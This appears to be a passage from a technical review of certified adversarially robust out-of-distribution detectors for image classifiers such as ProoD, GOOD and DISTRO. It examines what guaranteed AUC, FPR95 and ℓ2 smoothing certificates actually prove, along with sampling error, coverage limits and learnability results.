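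Detection improved less consistently. With the published ProoD models, the denoiser raised the average adversarial AUC by 19 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Franco and colleagues retrained the models with a common architecture, the gains were 7.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. On the retrained CIFAR-100 model, the denoiser also lowered the ℓ∞ guaranteed AUC from 37.7% to 29.7%. The discriminator provides that guarantee, but the ID scores pass through the denoiser, and any confidence lost there means fewer pairs can be certified.

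For the ℓ2 certificate, they start from the fact that a smoothed score between 0 and 1 has a slope of at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. Their theorem covers images whose largest smoothed class probability $p$ is above 1/2. It multiplies the slope by the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, within which the predicted class can't change, and concludes that the confidence inside that radius is at most

$$p + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

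The theorem's bound is valid but very loose. Once $p$ passes about 0.66, the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible confidence, and so places no limit on the confidence. At $p$ = 0.75, it is 1.29, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives $\Phi(2\Phi^{-1}(0.75))$, or 0.91, for the same radius.

Franco and colleagues describe the theorem as a new way to bound any classifier's confidence from above. Kumar and colleagues had already given a tighter upper bound in 2020, and theirs also works for $p$ below 1/2.

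### What DISTRO's ℓ2 figures measure

The ℓ2 "guaranteed AUC" that Franco and colleagues report is not a lower bound on the worst-case AUC, partly because it uses upper bounds for ID images and a score of 0 for every uncertified image. The radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ also differs between images, so the certificates don't correspond to any single attack budget. At $\sigma$ = 0.12, the radius is 0.003 for an image with $p$ = 0.51 and 0.28 for one with $p$ = 0.99.

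Franco and colleagues justify the zeros by saying that the limit on the slope fails when $p$ is at or below 1/2, but their proof shows it holds everywhere. An OOD image with $p$ = 0.49 might reach 0.68 within a distance of 0.06, yet the calculation gives it the lowest possible score.

Eight invented images show the combined effect. The last column gives the correct limits for $\sigma$ = 0.12 and a fixed radius of 0.06:

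| Image | Smoothed score | Score in the DISTRO calculation | Proven limit at radius 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.95 | 2.26 | at least 0.87 |
| ID | 0.85 | 1.68 | at least 0.70 |
| ID | 0.70 | 1.12 | at least 0.51 |
| ID | 0.60 | 0.80 | at least 0.40 |
| OOD | 0.65 | 0.96 | at most 0.81 |
| OOD | 0.49 | 0 | at most 0.68 |
| OOD | 0.45 | 0 | at most 0.65 |
| OOD | 0.30 | 0 | at most 0.49 |

The DISTRO calculation puts 15 of the 16 pairs in the right order, which gives an AUC of 93.75%. If the attacker can change only OOD images, the smoothed ID scores exceed the proven limits on the OOD scores in 12 pairs, which gives a guaranteed AUC of 75%. If the attacker can change both ID and OOD images, only 8 pairs are guaranteed to be in the right order, and the guaranteed AUC falls to 50%.

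The smoothed scores also have an AUC of 93.75% without any attack. The two figures match because the expression in the theorem rises with $p$, so applying it to every image does not change their order. The reported ℓ2 figure is therefore the AUC of the smoothed detector on unperturbed images, with all scores at or below 50% counted as ties. It measures how well detection survives random noise, but it does not depend on what an attacker does.

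On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 figure was 89.0% for DISTRO, 52.4% for ProoD and 48.9% for an ordinary classifier. DISTRO's large improvement is unsurprising, because its denoiser was made to remove this kind of random noise. The released ATOM model had the highest figure, 97.2%, although its adversarial AUC was 44.7%. The 97.2% is also hard to reconcile with ATOM's certified classification accuracy of 0%, which Franco and colleagues attribute to any slight perturbation activating the model's output for OOD images.

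The ℓ2 calculation also affects the paper's headline result. Franco and colleagues report an improvement of about 13% on CIFAR-10, averaged over 13 measures of accuracy and detection, three of which use that calculation. Without those three, DISTRO's lead over ProoD shrinks from 13.0 to 7.4 points. Nearly all of the remaining lead comes from results under standard attacks, which the denoiser's randomness can weaken.

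A valid figure would need little extra computation. Franco and colleagues already sampled 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and the same samples would give proper upper limits for every OOD image at any chosen radius.

### Why ℓ2 certificates do not reach ℓ∞ claims

Smoothing guarantees can't replace the ℓ∞ guarantees of GOOD and ProoD. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 on a CIFAR image requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.55, more than four times the noise level $\sigma$ = 0.12. At this distance, the upper bound for a smoothed score of 0.30 is 0.99998, and even for a score of 0.10 it is 0.9996.

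Franco and colleagues recognise that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures are not comparable and suggest counting only images whose certified radius is at least $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. No image could qualify with their settings, because 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 0.38 at $\sigma$ = 0.12, even when their vote is unanimous. Reaching the required 0.55 would take about 3.6 million unanimous copies.

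More noise doesn't solve the problem, because $\sigma$ would have to be 1.1 to bring $\varepsilon/\sigma$ back to 0.5, and that is larger than the whole range of a pixel value. Higher resolution doesn't help either. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the noise and twice the certified ℓ2 radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But $\sqrt{d}$ doubles as well, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. For a 224×224 colour image, a change of 0.01 per value is an ℓ2 distance of 3.9, and Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracy on ImageNet was already down to 12% at a distance of 3.0.

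An ℓ2 certificate at radius 0.06 on a CIFAR image covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.0011 per value, about a quarter of one brightness level. AdvRAD's certificates at radius 0.2 cover even less per value, about a tenth of a level, because its images are larger. A smoothing certificate at radius 0.06 does cover a change of 0.05 to a single pixel value, which an interval method's ℓ∞ guarantee at radius 0.01 does not.

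## What a guaranteed AUC says about a detector in use

A detector in use accepts or rejects each input at one threshold, but the guaranteed AUC combines all thresholds into one number. A detector with a high guaranteed AUC may therefore still accept altered OOD inputs at the threshold its users have chosen.

### AUC and FPR95

Suppose 94 of 100 ID images score above every certified upper bound on the OOD images' scores, and the other six score below all of those bounds. The guaranteed AUC is then 94%. A threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images must accept one of the six, so it lies below every OOD bound, and we have no proof that the detector rejects any OOD image. The guaranteed FPR95, a proven upper bound on the share of OOD images that pass this threshold after any perturbation in the ball, is therefore 100%. A threshold just above the highest OOD bound would accept 94% of the ID images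 and provably reject every OOD image.

More generally, 5% of ID images score below the 95% threshold. If $\varphi$ is the guaranteed FPR95, these ID images also score below the bounds of a share $\varphi$ of the OOD images, so at least $0.05\,\varphi$ of all pairs have no proof. This gives

$$\varphi \;\le\; 20\,(1 - \mathrm{GAUC})$$

A guaranteed AUC of 95% or less therefore puts no limit on the FPR95. Above 95%, the limit tightens quickly. The GOOD100 model for house numbers has a guaranteed AUC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10, so its FPR95 is guaranteed to be at most about 38%.

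Few detectors come near that level. Meinke and colleagues measured the FPR95 of ProoD and its competitors at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01:

| Detector | ID data, OOD data | Guaranteed AUC | Clean FPR95 | Adversarial FPR95 | Guaranteed FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 52.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 46.1% | 48.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet, cars | 65.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
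| GOOD80, retrained | CIFAR-10, LSUN classrooms | 70.6% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 100% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 83.9% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | Restricted ImageNet, cars | 86.9% | 51.7% | 62.3% | 63.7% |

At the usual threshold, ProoD rejects every unaltered photograph of a car but accepts every attacked one. A tighter verifier would not help, because the attack found actual images that ProoD accepts. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, ProoD and outlier exposure perform almost the same under attack at this threshold. With GOOD80, by contrast, the attack got only a quarter of the classroom images accepted, but the certificate leaves open the possibility that a better attack would get all of them accepted.

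ProoD's discriminator alone does better than the full detector, as it does on guaranteed AUC, because the full detector loses certificates when its classifier is unsure about ID images. For example, if the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images were a confidence of 0.70, the full detector could certify a rejection only if the discriminator bound were below 0.67 after the bias shift of 3, or below about 0.09 before it. The discriminator alone avoids this problem, but it accepts about half of the unaltered cars.

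For CIFAR-10 models, Franco and colleagues averaged the guaranteed FPR95 over several OOD datasets, including pure noise. The average was 100% for the released ProoD model and for DISTRO, which adds a denoiser to ProoD. It was 72.45% for the released GOOD80 model, which therefore provably rejects at least 27.55% of altered OOD images on average. Their retrained ProoD reached 91.90%, but adding the denoiser raised this to 99.96%.

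Meinke and colleagues conclude that useful bounds on the FPR95 under attack were "beyond all current methods". That is slightly too strong, given the figures for GOOD80 and their own discriminator, and the 38% limit that follows from GOOD100's result on house numbers. But it fairly describes detectors that also keep high classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 or Restricted ImageNet.

### Reporting more than one number

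Evaluating a detector at a single threshold can also be misleading. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* introduces its certified AUC because each image's certified radius depends heavily on the threshold, so a poorly chosen threshold can make a good detector look bad. In the example with 100 ID images, moving the threshold past one ID image changes the guaranteed FPR from 0% to 100%.

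The same certified bounds can give the whole guaranteed ROC curve, which shows the proven rejection rate at every threshold. A partial AUC is a shorter summary. It could, for instance, count only the pairs that involve the lowest-scoring 10% of ID images, since a threshold that accepts at least 90% of ID images can reject only these. In the example, six of the ten lowest ID images score below every OOD bound and four score above every bound, so the guaranteed partial AUC is 40%, compared with 94% for the full AUC. The ProoD and DISTRO papers report no partial AUC, although computing one would need no new bounds.

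For some detectors, computing the whole curve takes almost no computation beyond the ordinary scores. A network is 1-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance $\varepsilon$ changes its score by at most $\varepsilon$. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses this property to get a certified AUC for ℓ2 attacks directly from those scores. If the attacker can move both ID and OOD inputs, a pair is safe when the ID score is more than $2\varepsilon$ above the OOD score. If an OOD input scores below $\lambda - \varepsilon$, such a network provably rejects every perturbed version of it at threshold $\lambda$. Counting those inputs gives a guaranteed FPR at any threshold and radius.

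More recent work also certifies a "false positive rate" that means something else. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents WARDEN, a detector that updates itself during use with inputs it considers clear outliers. Its certificate limits the share of ID inputs that it flags by mistake. In a test of that certificate, an attacker moved each outlier part of the way towards the nearest ID example in the network's feature space:

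| Distance moved | ID inputs flagged (mean) | Outliers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The false-alarm rate never rose, as the certificate guarantees, but the detection rate fell almost to zero. These moves are in feature space and can be much larger than those caused by an imperceptible change to the pixels. Still, the result shows that a guaranteed false-alarm rate does not guarantee that the detector catches altered OOD inputs.

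### Comparison with chance

A detector that ignores the image and draws a fresh random number as its score has an expected AUC of 50%, and perturbing the image cannot change that. (If the number were a fixed function of the pixels, an attacker could try slightly different images until one received a high score.) ProoD's guaranteed AUC of 46.1% against CIFAR-100 is lower than this, so on its own it doesn't show that the detector is useful. The guarantee is interesting because the same detector has a clean AUC of 89.8%.

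Mixing random scores with an ordinary detector doesn't easily give the same combination of clean and worst-case AUC. Outlier exposure has a clean AUC of 91.1% on this pair of datasets, and we can take its worst-case AUC to be 0, since attacks already reduce it to 0.9%. Suppose a single weighted coin toss, made before any images are scored, decides whether all of them get random scores or all get outlier exposure's scores. For an expected worst-case AUC of 46.1%, the probability of random scores has to be 92.2%. The expected clean AUC is then 0.922 × 50% + 0.078 × 91.1%, or about 53%.

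A better use of randomness comes closer to ProoD. It keeps only outlier exposure's decision to accept or reject each image at its 95% threshold, and orders images with the same decision at random. An ID image outscores an OOD image whenever the detector accepts the first and rejects the second, and half the time when the two decisions agree. The detector accepts 95% of ID images and 52.2% of unaltered OOD images, rejecting the other 47.8%, so its clean AUC is (95% + 47.8%)/2 = 71.4%.

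At worst, an attacker gets every OOD image accepted. The 95% of ID images that the detector also accepts then win half of their comparisons, so the expected AUC is at least 47.5%. This guarantee holds at any radius and requires no verifier, yet the detector may accept every altered OOD image. Discarding the confidence only prevents altered images from scoring above accepted ID images.

ProoD's guarantee is 1.4 points lower than this baseline's, and its clean AUC is 18.4 points higher. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than it looks when ProoD is compared with a coin. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, the baseline has a clean AUC of 78.7% and the same guarantee of 47.5%, while ProoD has a clean AUC of 91.5% and a guarantee of 19.7%, so neither is clearly better.

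A guaranteed AUC above 50% does imply some protection. Let $J$ be the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the share of ID images accepted and the guaranteed ceiling on the share of OOD images accepted. The guaranteed ROC curve can then lie at most $J$ above the diagonal, which limits the area under it to $1 - (1-J)^2/2$. Rearranging gives

$$J \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{2\,(1 - \mathrm{GAUC})}$$

If a detector has a guaranteed AUC of 94%, then at some threshold the share of OOD images it rejects exceeds the share of ID images it rejects by at least 65 points. ProoD's guaranteed AUC of 57.5% on Restricted ImageNet against flowers ensures a gap of only 8 points, and a guarantee of 50% or less ensures no gap. The formula also doesn't identify the threshold, which may reject far more ID images than users would tolerate.

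### Sampling error

Another sample of test images from the same two sources would give a somewhat different guaranteed AUC. We therefore need a confidence interval to draw conclusions about the sources themselves, even when every certified bound is exact.

The usual formula for averages of independent observations doesn't apply directly, because each image appears in many pairs. Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues solved this problem in *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve* with McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity can differ from its average if no single observation affects it much. Their result is for the ordinary AUC, but the same argument works for the guaranteed AUC if we replace each OOD score with its certified bound.

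With $m$ ID images and $n$ OOD images, replacing one ID image affects only its $n$ pairs out of $mn$, so the guaranteed AUC changes by at most $1/m$. Replacing one OOD image changes it by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality adds up the squares of these limits over all images:

$$m\cdot\frac{1}{m^2} + n\cdot\frac{1}{n^2} = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}$$

The probability that the measured value exceeds the true one by $t$ or more is then at most

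$$\exp\!\left(\frac{-2t^2}{1/m + 1/n}\right)$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin to subtract:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ = 0.05. These are the margins for 10,000 ID images:

| OOD images | Margin |
|---|---|
| 300 | 7.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.7 points |

ProoD's guaranteed AUC of 46.1% against CIFAR-100 was computed on 1,000 OOD images, so it supports a guarantee of at least 42.0% for CIFAR-100 images in general. Against LSUN classrooms, with only 300 images, the guarantee drops from 58.3% to 51.1%. For Restricted ImageNet, Meinke and colleagues used 400 images from each OOD dataset, so the margin for sampling error is at least 6.1 points regardless of the number of ID images.

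Estimating an AUC precisely takes more data than estimating an error rate. By Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, 10,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images give an AUC estimate only as precise as an error-rate estimate from 909 images. Adding ID images hardly helps when there are few OOD images. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images would cut the margin by more than half.

McDiarmid's inequality holds for any distribution of scores, so its margin is usually wider than necessary. DeLong's method, the standard choice in statistics, estimates the variance of the measured AUC from how much the share of correctly ordered pairs differs from image to image. With 10,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, its one-sided 95% margin is at most about 2.7 points. The method assumes the measured AUC is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for samples of this size unless the AUC is very close to 0% or 100%.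 Cortes and Mohri (2004) derived intervals in *Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the ROC Curve* that need only the error rate and the number of examples in each class, with no assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

All these intervals assume that the detector was fixed before anyone looked at the test images. Meinke and colleagues used separate images to choose ProoD's bias shift, so their results meet this condition. If they had used the test set to pick the best of their seven shifts, $\ln(1/\delta)$ would become $\ln(7/\delta)$ and the margin for 1,000 OOD images would grow from 4.1 to 5.2 points.

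The threshold also varies with the sample used to choose it. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, divided about 530,000 extra SVHN images into 53 sets of 10,000. They used each set to choose a threshold meant to flag 10% of ID images, then tested it on the remaining images. The share flagged varied around 10% as theory predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. For a threshold meant to accept 95% of ID images, the same theory gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 points with a sample of 10,000 ID images, but 2 points with 100.

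Novello and colleagues then corrected whole ROC curves so that, with 99% probability, the curves don't understate the false-alarm rate at any threshold. On near-OOD data, the correction lowered the AUC of plain confidence from 87.7% to 86.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 78.9% for CIFAR-100. It accounts for chance variation in the ID images but not in the OOD images, and the OOD variation is the larger source of error when the OOD sample is small.

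### When OOD inputs are rare

ROC curves don't depend on how common each class is, which Macskassy and Provost (2004) count as an advantage in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*. This independence makes detectors easier to compare, but it also means the AUC can't show how often an alarm is correct.

Take ProoD on CIFAR-10 with the 95% threshold. It flags 5% of ID images and, without an attack, 52% of CIFAR-100 images. Suppose it processes 100,000 images in two settings:

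| | Half the images are OOD | One image in 1,000 is OOD |
|---|---|---|
| OOD images flagged | 26,000 | 52 |
| ID images flagged | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 91% | 1% |

The AUC is the same in both settings. With rare OOD images, a reviewer would look at about 97 images for every one that was OOD. Under the attack in the earlier table, the detector would flag only 0.3% of OOD images, so the 100 altered images would probably cause no correct alarms. The reviewer would still have to check 4,995 false alarms.

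Even a detector that caught all 100 OOD images could flag at most 0.1% of ID images if half of its alarms were to be correct, so its threshold would have to accept at least 99.9% of ID images. By the same reasoning as for FPR95, a detector can have a guaranteed AUC of 99.9% without being certified to reject any OOD image at that threshold.

Unlike the AUC, the area under a precision–recall curve depends on the class proportions, which can also make it misleading. Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed area of 93.9% for ProoD on CIFAR-10, alongside a guaranteed AUC of 59.6%. They treat ID images as the positive class, and each test has ten of them for every OOD image, so random scores would give an area of about 90.9%. On CIFAR-100, the guaranteed area of 89.7% is below that level, even though it looks high.

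Meinke and colleagues suggest choosing ProoD's bias shift based on the share of OOD inputs expected in the application. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, the shift would be ln 999, or about 6.9. This is larger than any shift they tried and would raise the certified bounds further. But the past frequency of OOD inputs is a poor guide when someone is attacking the system, because the attacker decides how many to send.

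## Which inputs the certificate covers

A guaranteed AUC rests on certified upper bounds $U(z_j)$ for a finite list of OOD test images $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Written out, the proven statement is

$$\text{for every } j \in \{1,\dots,n\} \text{ and every } z' \in B_\varepsilon(z_j): \quad S(z') \le U(z_j)$$

The certificate covers every point in the balls around the $n$ listed images. It gives no guarantee for an OOD image outside these balls, even one from the same dataset.

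A ball of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR image can contain up to $5^{3072}$, or about $10^{2147}$, different image files that look almost identical, because each value can move by up to two of the usual 256 brightness levels in either direction. But shifting the image sideways by one pixel normally takes it out of the ball, because a single pair of neighbouring pixels that differ by three levels is enough. At the radius of 0.001 that Berrada and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the ball contains only one such file, the original. A guarantee at that radius matters only if the attacker can feed the network finer values than an image file can hold.

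### The dispute over "worst case"

A reviewer of the GOOD paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues, published at NeurIPS, called the phrase "worst case OOD detection" misleading because it suggests a guarantee for arbitrary OOD data, although the proofs cover only balls around particular outliers. The reviewer added that the method could, in principle, give no extra robustness on a new OOD dataset.

In their reply, also published by NeurIPS, Bitterwolf and colleagues agreed that the term was ambiguous and proposed "adversarially robust OOD detection" instead. They conceded that the carry-over from training outliers to other datasets is an observation that nobody can prove, and added that the same is true of certified robustness on ID images. The reviewer raised the paper's score from 5 to 8 but still saw a difference between the two cases, because future OOD images may come from a source that nobody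 has tested, while future ID images come from the same source as the tested ones and so involve only sampling uncertainty.

Taking the worst case over the OOD images as well as the perturbations would fit the phrase better, but Meinke and colleagues note that one confident mistake brings that value close to zero. In the running example, the highest score in any OOD ball is 0.97. Only one of the four ID scores exceeds it, so the stricter value is 25%, while the worst-case AUC is 68.75%. Adding one OOD image with a score of 1 to a test set of 10,000 would reduce the stricter value to 0 but lower the worst-case AUC by at most 0.01 percentage points.

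The reviewer is right about the wording, but as Meinke and colleagues point out, the stricter number would hardly distinguish one detector from another. It would also be impossible to compute, because a verifier would have to maximise the score over all the images that belong to none of the classes, and nobody has a mathematical description of that set.

A workable compromise is to report the lowest guaranteed AUC across several OOD datasets. If future OOD inputs are a mixture of those sources with weights $w_k$, the guaranteed AUC for the mixture is, apart from sampling error,

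$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{GAUC}_k \;\ge\; \min_k \mathrm{GAUC}_k$$

The minimum therefore holds for every mixture, even one an attacker chooses. For ProoD on CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues report results on 11 OOD datasets not used in training. The minimum is 35.0%, against uniform noise.

### OOD datasets absent from training

Both papers computed a fresh certificate for every test image, so their values on new datasets are proofs about those images and involve no extrapolation. The empirical finding is that networks trained to have low bounds on one outlier collection often have low bounds elsewhere too. These are the guaranteed AUCs from Bitterwolf and colleagues for GOOD and from Meinke and colleagues for ProoD:

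| Detector and ID data | Held-out images from the training outlier collection | Highest on an unseen dataset | Lowest on an unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD100, MNIST | 97.7% | 100% (uniform noise) | 1.8% (Omniglot characters) |
| GOOD100, SVHN | 96.8% | 99.8% (uniform noise) | 73.5% (smooth noise) |
| GOOD80, CIFAR-10 | 55.9% | 95.3% (uniform noise) | 38.0% (SVHN) |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | 47.7% | 82.2% (LSUN scenes) | 35.0% (uniform noise) |
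| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | 18.6% | 28.5% (LSUN scenes) | 9.0% (smooth noise) |
| ProoD, Restricted ImageNet | 50.1% | 79.7% (uniform noise) | 52.7% (smooth noise) |

The guarantee often carries over fully to datasets not seen in training. On Restricted ImageNet, the guaranteed AUC was higher for every unseen dataset than for held-out images from the training outlier collection. On CIFAR-10, it was higher for eight of ProoD's 11 unseen datasets.

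The digit classifier's high guarantee on one dataset did not carry over to others. Its guaranteed AUC was 99.3% against notMNIST, a set of letters from printed fonts, but 3.3% against the handwritten letters of EMNIST and 1.8% against Omniglot, which contains hand-drawn characters from many alphabets. The certificate evidently depends more on the style of the drawing than on whether it shows a digit. A dataset that is easy for one certified detector can also be hard for another. On CIFAR-10, GOOD80 had its highest guaranteed AUC against uniform noise, while ProoD had its lowest.

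Most of the unseen datasets consist of ordinary photographs, like the training outliers, so the evidence for carry-over is strongest for new collections of photographs. Neither paper tested medical scans or screenshots, for example.

### Larger radii

A certificate for one radius doesn't extend to a larger one, but a verifier can run again with the larger radius. ProoD and GOOD80 kept much of their guarantee on CIFAR-10 at about three times the training radius, but in other cases the guarantee fell sharply. When Bitterwolf and colleagues raised the radius for digits from 0.3 to 0.4, GOOD100's guaranteed AUC dropped from 78.0% to 48.8% against pictures of clothing and from 99.4% to 75.9% against CIFAR-10. For GOOD80 on house numbers, doubling the radius to 0.06 reduced the guarantee against uniform noise from 99.7% to 28.6%. The adversarial AUC stayed at 99.7%, so the drop may reflect looser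 bounds rather than a weaker detector.

A second reviewer asked for much larger balls, since an OOD image usually stays OOD under changes that anyone would notice. For their reply, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained models at a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) and compared them with models trained at 0.01. All the guaranteed AUCs below are for the larger radius:

| ID data, OOD data | Trained at 0.01 | Trained at 8/255 |
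|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 97.3% |
| SVHN, uniform noise | 1.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 36.7% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 34.4% | 17.9% |

These models predate the paper's final version, so their figures differ slightly from those of the published models. For house numbers, training at the larger radius accounts for nearly all of the difference. For CIFAR-10, the larger radius improved the guarantee against one dataset but halved it against another, and Bitterwolf and colleagues called the results inconclusive.

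For networks without certified training, the largest power-of-ten perturbation radius at which IBP guarantees a non-zero AUC was $10^{-6}$ for ACET, $10^{-7}$ for outlier exposure and smaller still for an ordinary classifier. The smallest change an image file can record is one brightness level, about 0.004, so these certificates cover no altered image file.

### Results from learning theory

Learning theory can be used to study whether any method could be guaranteed to detect new OOD inputs well. In the PAC framework, a task is learnable if some method, given enough data, gets close to the best possible performance with high probability. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) derives a necessary condition for learnability and uses it to prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several settings. Some assumptions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold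 in practice, and the paper also gives exact conditions under which detection is learnable in some practical settings.

A small example shows how learning can be impossible. Suppose ID inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs are spread evenly over either the lower or the upper half of that range. The learner sees only ID data, which is the same in both cases, so it has to choose the same score. An equal mixture of the two kinds of OOD input has the same distribution as the ID data, so any score has an AUC of 50% against the mixture, with ties counted as half. The score's AUCs in the two cases therefore average 50%. Someone who knew which half contained the OOD inputs could reach 75% by scoring the other half higher.

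The difficulty disappears if OOD inputs never fall between 0 and 1, because the learner can then accept only the range where it has seen ID data. Training outliers also help, but only if they show where future OOD inputs will lie.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every problem in a family, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the problem. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they give algorithms and data requirements for the learnable cases.

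These theorems describe what a method can learn from data. A guaranteed AUC applies only to one trained network and a fixed list of images, so an impossibility theorem can't invalidate it, and a learnability theorem alone doesn't extend it to new OOD images.

### When ID and OOD inputs overlap

If the ball around an OOD input $z$ contains an ID input $x$, no score $S$ can guarantee that $x$ ranks above $z$ under attack. The attacker can turn $z$ into $x$, so the highest score in the ball is at least $S(x)$. The attacked input also scores at least as high as every other ID input that scores no higher than $x$.

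Suppose there are $m$ ID and $m$ OOD images, and each OOD ball contains a different ID image. The OOD image whose ball contains the lowest-scoring ID image loses at least one pair, the next at least two, and so on up to $m$. At least $m(m+1)/2$ of the $m^2$ pairs are lost, so

$$\mathrm{WCAUC} \;\le\; \frac{m-1}{2m} \;<\; 50\%$$

If the attacker can change ID images too, an ID image and an OOD image within $2\varepsilon$ of each other cannot be certified as correctly ranked, because the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where they get the same score.

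A related limit exists even without an attack. When a handwritten stroke could be an "l" or a 1, whether it counts as OOD depends on what the writer meant, which no function of the pixels can recover. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that GOOD100's mean confidence was highest on the letters i and l. It was generally low on o, although people often can't tell that letter from a zero, and surprisingly high on y. They conclude that the network uses different features than people do.

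This overlap explains little of the digit classifier's guaranteed AUC of 3.3% against letters. The test set has equally many images of each of the 26 letters, so even if every i, l and o outscored every digit, the AUC would fall by at most 3/26, or 11.5 percentage points. Few of the balls are likely to contain a test digit, because moving a pen stroke by one pixel can change some pixel values by nearly 1, far more than the radius of 0.3.

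OOD collections can also contain ID classes by mistake. If a share $r$ of the supposed OOD test images comes from the same source as the ID images, the expected clean AUC is at most $1 - r/2$, because any detector ranks those images correctly against ID images only half the time on average. If 10% of the images are like this, no detector's expected AUC, clean or guaranteed, can exceed 95%. The 80 Million Tiny Images collection has this problem, so some high confidences on its images are correct. But GOOD80's guaranteed AUC was even lower, at 42.3%, on a set of ImageNet pictures that excludes the CIFAR-10 classes, so mislabelled test images are not the main reason for its low guarantees.

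### Changes outside the ball

Many simple changes to an image leave it recognisable but move it outside an ℓ∞ ball:

- **Shifts and rotations** replace pixel values with those of their neighbours. At a sharp edge, this changes some values by almost the full range.
- **Blur** mixes neighbouring values. Averaging each pixel with the ones to its left and right changes the values beside a black–white edge by 0.33, just outside the MNIST radius.
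- **Patches**, such as stickers, change few values by a lot. A 5×5 patch affects only 75 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image but can change each of them by up to 1.
- **Brightening** the whole image by three of 256 levels already exceeds a radius of 0.01.

Meinke and colleagues list the restriction to ℓ∞ balls as a limitation. They note that ProoD's architecture could also be used with other perturbations, but that this would require more than IBP. In principle, though, IBP can handle patches by giving every value under the patch the range from 0 to 1 and keeping the rest fixed. A 5×5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR image, and the largest of the 784 bounds would be a certified upper bound for any position. It might well be too loose to use, because ProoD's training kept bounds low only for small changes to all values.

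A larger ball doesn't solve the problem. Ideally, a detector would reject a picture of a chair after any change that doesn't make it resemble an ID class, but no ball contains exactly those images. At a radius of 0.5, every ball contains the same uniform grey image. If the attacker can also change ID images, no pair of an ID and an OOD image is guaranteed to be ranked correctly, because the attacker can turn both into that grey image.

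An attacker who can choose the OOD image may not need a perturbation. If a detector accepts a share $p$ of unaltered OOD images, the chance that at least one of $k$ random images gets through is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 1%, 300 tries give the attacker a 95% chance of success. ProoD accepts 48% of CIFAR-100 images at its usual threshold, so two tries give a 73% chance.

The certificate also does not cover attacks that lower the scores of ID images. In their reply to the reviewers, Bitterwolf and colleagues mention using IBP to compute lower bounds on GOOD's confidence in the original class around ID images. These bounds were useful only at very small radii, so GOOD offers practically no guarantee that it will accept a slightly altered ID image.

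### The case against common detection scores

A more basic objection is that the certified score may not measure whether an input is OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only to separate its own classes need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else. Confidence measures only how strongly the classifier favors one ID label, and feature-based scores measure only how unusual the input's features are. A cat–dog classifier could label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs.

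They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and a standard feature-distance score had an AUC of only 53.7%. Confidence failed in both directions on networks trained on ImageNet:

- ID photographs that show several classes get low confidence because more than one label fits. Confidence-type scores separated them from OOD images with an AUC of only about 60%.
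- Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got confidences like those of ID images, and detection was no better than chance.

Across 14 networks, scores based on the logits had an average FPR95 above 60%.

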